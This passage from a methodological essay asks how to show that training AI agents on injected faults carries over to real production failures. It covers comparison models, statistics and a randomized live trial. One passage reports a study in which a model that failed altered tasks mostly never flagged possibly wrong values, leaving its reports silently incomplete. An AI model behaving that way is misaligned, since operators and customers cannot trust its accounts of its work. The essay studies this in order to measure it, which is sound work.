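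*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about artificial corruptions as a test. It examined models that label the parts of street scenes and found that their performance under artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with their performance on real images taken in bad weather and at night. This may be partly because artificial fog resembles real fog, whereas ImageNetV2 contains no particular corruption to imitate. Models that are better in general will also tend to do well on both tests. The correlation is relevant to choosing among models, but it does not show whether training on the corruptions would help.

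### What carries over to agents

The base rate affects agents in the same way. At the rates Kraishan measured (58.8% of wrong values reported, 26.8% false alarms), about 69% of an agent's reports would be right if half of all runs contained a wrong value, but only about 2% if one run in a hundred did. Training only on tasks that contain faults gives an agent no incentive to avoid false alarms, and a test with equal numbers of faulty and clean tasks will barely show the problem.

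The encouraging results from coding agents carry over less well to production failures. In those tests, the agent starts with an issue report or a failing test, so it never has to detect the fault itself, and the base rate of faults doesn't affect the results. The results are therefore better evidence about faults that produce a visible error or alert than about silent ones.

Pretraining is the biggest difference between today's agents and the older models. Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas a large language model has already been trained on many error messages, bug reports and accounts of outages. Image research suggests that such exposure matters. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared networks trained on real photographs with networks trained on generated images. Under one kind of noise, the accuracy of a standard network trained on photographs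 fell from 80.1% to 56.3%, while that of its counterpart trained on generated images fell from 42.9% to 5.1%. The paper attributes this to the noise and blur already present in real photographs.

Pretraining also seems to have helped the bug detectors. After the same two phases of training, CuBERT found 46 of the 336 real wrong-variable bugs, while a network without comparable pretraining found 4. Pretraining wasn't enough for CuBERT to do well on real bugs when it trained only on injected ones, though CuBERT is tiny by current standards.

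A large model's pretraining probably helps most with errors whose meaning is common knowledge, such as a rate limit, but the model can't learn from it which of an airline's records are stale. Real failures are also harder to use as a test because a model may have already seen them. Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, argue that collections of real bugs can't rule this out, and recommend adding newly generated ones. A control model trained without faults keeps the comparison fair, but if both models have already learned the answer, the test can't show whether fault training would have helped.

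## What study would justify a claim of transfer to production?

A study that justifies a claim of transfer to production must show that a fault-trained agent beats its control on failures that were not injected, and must rule out simpler explanations for the difference. It needs a laboratory stage, which tests both agents on types of injected fault withheld from training, and a live stage, which sends real customers' requests to one agent or the other. The laboratory stage is cheaper and helps explain why an agent does better, but only the live stage measures performance in production.

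### Five models to compare

The fault-trained model needs four comparisons, and each one removes a different rival explanation.

| Compared with | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The control got worse during its own training |
| Clean-trained control | Any extra practice with tools would have helped as much |
| Model trained on the test types | A poor result only means that nobody could learn to handle these faults |
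| Starting model with automatic retries | A few lines of software would have done as well |

The first comparison matters because more than half of the 8.9-point lead on execution errors in Zhou and colleagues' study came from a drop in the control's score. The model trained on the test types provides an upper reference, which is also needed to calculate the transfer ratio. Its training should use other instances of those types, never the test cases.

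Researchers often leave out the last comparison. Zhou and colleagues mention retry policies as an alternative to training but did not test one. A retry policy would probably have outperformed training on their execution errors, because every error in that test cleared after one call. Software that repeated the starting model's first call should have restored that model to about its clean score of 60.8%, while the fault-trained model scored 41.2% without such software.

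The retry software should repeat only calls that are safe to repeat, and it should stop after a few attempts. Retrying can't fix an outdated price or an exhausted quota, so if the trained model does better on those faults, that is better evidence that training was necessary. If the production system already retries failed calls, all the models should run with retries on.

Even with equal budgets, prompts, tools and step limits, each kind of training needs several runs, because two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one fault-trained and one clean-trained model has a standard error of 2.8 points from this variation alone. Five runs of each reduce it to 1.3 points. Adding test cases doesn't reduce this error, because a lucky training run can raise the scores on all of them.

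### The number of types limits the claim

Suppose a study withholds six fault types, and the fault-trained model's gains over its control are 12, 9, 8, 1, 0 and −3 points, an average of 4.5. To estimate the gain on a seventh type, the researcher has to treat these gains as a sample of six values. Their standard deviation is 6.0, so the standard error of the average is 6.0 / √6, or about 2.4. With six values, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from about −1.8 to 10.8 points. This interval includes zero, so the average gain on types of this kind could be zero.

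More instances would not change this. If K is the number of types and n the number of instances per type, then

(standard error)² = τ² / K + σ² / (K × n),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between types and σ is the standard deviation of the gain between instances of one type. A larger n shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched.

If each type had 1,000 instances and the researcher treated all 6,000 as independent, the interval would be roughly 2.7 to 6.3 points. That is a reasonable estimate of how much the training helps on these six types, but it greatly overstates what the study shows about new ones. With the same average and spread, the study would need ten types for the interval for new types to exclude zero.

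Zhou and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling test cases, which keeps the fault types fixed. Treating their six execution errors as a sample of fault types instead gives 95% intervals of about 4.6 to 13.2 points for the gain over the clean-trained control and about 0 to 8.2 points for the gain over the starting model. The first gain is still distinguishable from zero, but the second is borderline. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the six errors are close to a single type and each score comes from one training run.

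The calculation assumes that the withheld fault types are a random sample of the types the claim is about. Developers tend to inject whatever is easy to inject, and no formula corrects for that. A better study would list the types found in production records and withhold a random sample of them.

### Why one environment is not enough

The same kind of fault can do much more damage in one application than in another. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the information that agents receive in two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, while Toolathlon has tasks that span several software applications. There were 12 families of alteration, each of which removed information, added irrelevant material or introduced errors in either the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work or the tool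 descriptions. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, once unaltered and once for each family.

On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedures did the most damage, and irrelevant material hurt more than missing or false information. On Toolathlon, changes to the user's request did the most damage, and missing information hurt most. These comparisons use the five models with complete results. A developer who chose training faults by their effect on APEX-Agents would have neglected the biggest problem on Toolathlon.

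The models' robustness on one benchmark didn't carry over to the other either. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5% of its clean score on APEX-Agents, the least of any model, but 28.1% on Toolathlon. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two sets of losses is about 0.05, calculated from the reported figures. Some of this disagreement is noise, since each model ran each version of a task once and some solved only three or four of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks. Still, a gain in one environment is weak evidence of a gain in another.

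Two environments are enough to reveal such differences but far too few to estimate how large they usually are. If the gain is 6 points in one and 3 in the other, the same calculation gives a 95% interval of about −15 to 24 points for the average gain across environments. The interval is this wide because, with only two environments, it extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the mean, compared with 2.8 for five environments.

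When a study has many types and several environments, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw environments at random from those in the study, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw fault types in the same way, and then training runs.
3. For each combination, draw tasks with replacement, keeping all models' results on a task together.
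4. Calculate the average gain.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

This procedure gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. For the six gains above, it gives roughly 0 to 9 points instead of −1.8 to 10.8. With fewer than about ten types, the earlier formula is safer.

### Estimating the share of unseen failure types

Results on withheld types matter more to an operator whose service often produces new kinds of failure. The operator can use its own records to estimate how often this happens. Suppose it labels a random sample of 200 production failures by type, and 14 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then a 14 / 200, or 7%, chance that the next failure belongs to a type outside the sample.

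Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, developed the method for samples of animals and credited the formula to Alan Turing. One way to understand the formula is to remove each failure from the sample in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 199. For 14 of the 200 failures it doesn't, so 7% would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. The next failure will be compared with 200 failures instead of 199, so the estimated chance that its type is new is also about 7%.

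The estimate is imprecise in small samples. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error can be as large as about 0.61 / n, where n is the sample size. For 200 failures, the typical error could be up to 5.5 percentage points, though it is probably closer to two or three with only 14 types seen only once.

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the same calculation for deciding when to release software. The estimate is too high on average but can be too low in a given sample, although the paper calls it a conservative upper bound. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples. A team that needs a safe upper limit would therefore have to add a margin.

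The method also rests on several assumptions that production records can easily violate:

- **The failures are independent draws.** The team should count incidents rather than calls, because hundreds of identical entries from one outage would make new types look rarer than they are.
- **The records keep repeats.** A bug tracker that merges all reports of a problem into one ticket makes every type look like a one-off, which pushes the estimate to 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic records of every encounter for this reason.
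- **Silent failures are in the sample.** Otherwise the 7% applies only to failures that somebody noticed.
- **The software stays the same.** If the airline replaces its booking system tomorrow, the 200 old failures reveal nothing about the types the new system will add.

Pooling records from several versions doesn't solve the last problem, because the one-off failures may come from versions that no longer exist. The team has to start a new count after each major change, which leaves fewer failures to count and a less precise estimate. The agent is also part of the system, so a fault-trained model that makes different calls may run into failures the old one never reached.

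Injected faults can't replace the production sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this kind of estimate to automated software testing, where a program generates the inputs. There, it measures the chance that the same program will find something new, which may have little to do with what users do. For injected faults, it would measure the chance that the injector produces a new type of fault, which the injector's developers can already read from its code.

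### A randomized trial in live use

A randomized trial assigns each incoming task by chance to the fault-trained model or the clean-trained control. If customers often return, it is better to randomize by customer instead of by task, so that one model's mistake doesn't affect a task given to the other. Both models should run during the same weeks, because comparing this month's model with last month's would mix the effect of training with changes in the airline's system.

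The team should define the main outcome before the trial. For the booking agent, success could mean that the customer has exactly one correct booking at a price within the limit, or an honest report that no such booking was possible. Other outcomes to record include duplicate bookings, false alarms, and both the average and median number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. In Xu and colleagues' study of one model, altered information raised the average number of tokens in successful runs by 73% but barely changed the median, because a few runs became extremely long.

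Production failures are rare, so a trial that measures success over all tasks can easily miss the benefit of fault training. If 5% of tasks involve a failure and fault training raises success on those by 8 points, the gain over all tasks is only 0.4 points. With about 90% of tasks succeeding, the trial would need about 88,000 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. A trial that compared only the affected tasks, with success near 50%, would need about 600 of them per model, which means running about 12,000 tasks with each.

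To identify affected tasks, the team needs a record of failures that doesn't depend on the agents, because an agent that makes more calls will run into more failures. The record could combine the airline's own price history with results from a small program that tests the airline's search every minute. A task counts as affected if it arrived during an outage or involved a flight with an outdated price, whichever model handled it. If all 600 tasks come from three outages, the trial has tested only three failures, so the analysis should resample whole outages.

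### Why error logs are not enough

Error logs undercount silent failures because they record events such as a search that returns an outdated price as successes. The logs can also make the better model look worse.

Suppose each model handles 1,000 tasks, 100 of which involve an outdated price. The fault-trained model notices and reports 40 of these, while the control reports 10. The log therefore contains four times as many problems for the fault-trained model, even though fewer of its customers pay the wrong price (60, compared with 90 for the control).

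Asking the agents would not help much. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task it had solved in its original form. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that its input had been altered.

The trial therefore needs an audit of randomly chosen tasks, by people who don't know which model handled each one. If they check 500 of 9,500 apparently successful tasks and find 15 silent failures, the estimate for all 9,500 is 285.

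### Limiting harm

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot to production. Both models should meet the same requirement before entering a live trial. The trial can then begin with refundable tickets below a fixed price, protection against duplicate purchases, and human approval for irreversible actions.

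Human approval can hide the effect the trial is meant to measure. If a reviewer catches every wrong fare, both agents will seem equally good. The team should therefore record what each agent proposed before review, and score that proposal as well as the final booking.

Someone outside the development team should have the authority to stop the trial under a rule written in advance, for example after two duplicate tickets. Serious harms should also be counted separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average can hide rare disasters. Even if 300 bookings produce no duplicate tickets, the true rate of duplicates could still be 1%.

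### The full protocol

1. State the claim, the service it covers and the smallest gain that would be worth having. In this example, it is 3 points on production failures.
2. Label a random sample of production failures, including silent ones found by audit, and estimate the share of unseen types.
3. Choose the training faults. Withhold at least ten types that a simple retry rule doesn't solve, and prepare tests in at least five environments.
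4. Write down the predictions, the scoring rules and the analysis, and deposit them with a third party.
5. Train the clean-trained control, the fault-trained model and the upper reference, with five runs each.
6. Test all five models on trained types, withheld types and clean tasks. Reweight the results to the production mix.
7. Replay incidents that happened after the training data ended.
8. Run the live trial with the fault-trained model and its control, and audit both.
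9. Report the result for every type and environment, including those where training did harm.

The predictions might look like this. The thresholds are examples, and a team should set its own according to what the training costs.

| Test | Prediction for the fault-trained model | Meaning if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of trained types | At least 10 points above the control | The training didn't work well enough to test transfer |
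| Withheld injected types | At least 5 points above the control, with an interval above zero | The study has not shown transfer to new types |
| Withheld types that retries can't solve | At least 3 points above the starting model with retries | The training may add little to simple software |
| Clean tasks | At most 1 point below the control | The training has a cost on ordinary tasks |
| Replayed incidents | At least 3 points above the control | The gain may depend on injection |
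| Production failures in live use | At least 3 points above the control, with an interval above zero | The study has not shown transfer to production |

A live trial can fail to confirm the predicted gain without refuting the claim of transfer. An interval of −1.8 to 10.8 points, for example, would be compatible with both no effect and a large one, so the team would need more data. An interval of −2 to 2 points would refute the claim, because even its upper end is below the smallest gain worth having. This holds only if the model passed the first test in the table, since otherwise it had no skill to transfer.

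A model could also pass every laboratory test and still produce that live result. The team should then conclude that the skill transfers between injected faults but not to failures in this service. A positive live result would also apply only to this service. To claim transfer to production in general, researchers would have to repeat the trial with several operators, and the number of services would limit the claim just as the number of fault types does in the laboratory.
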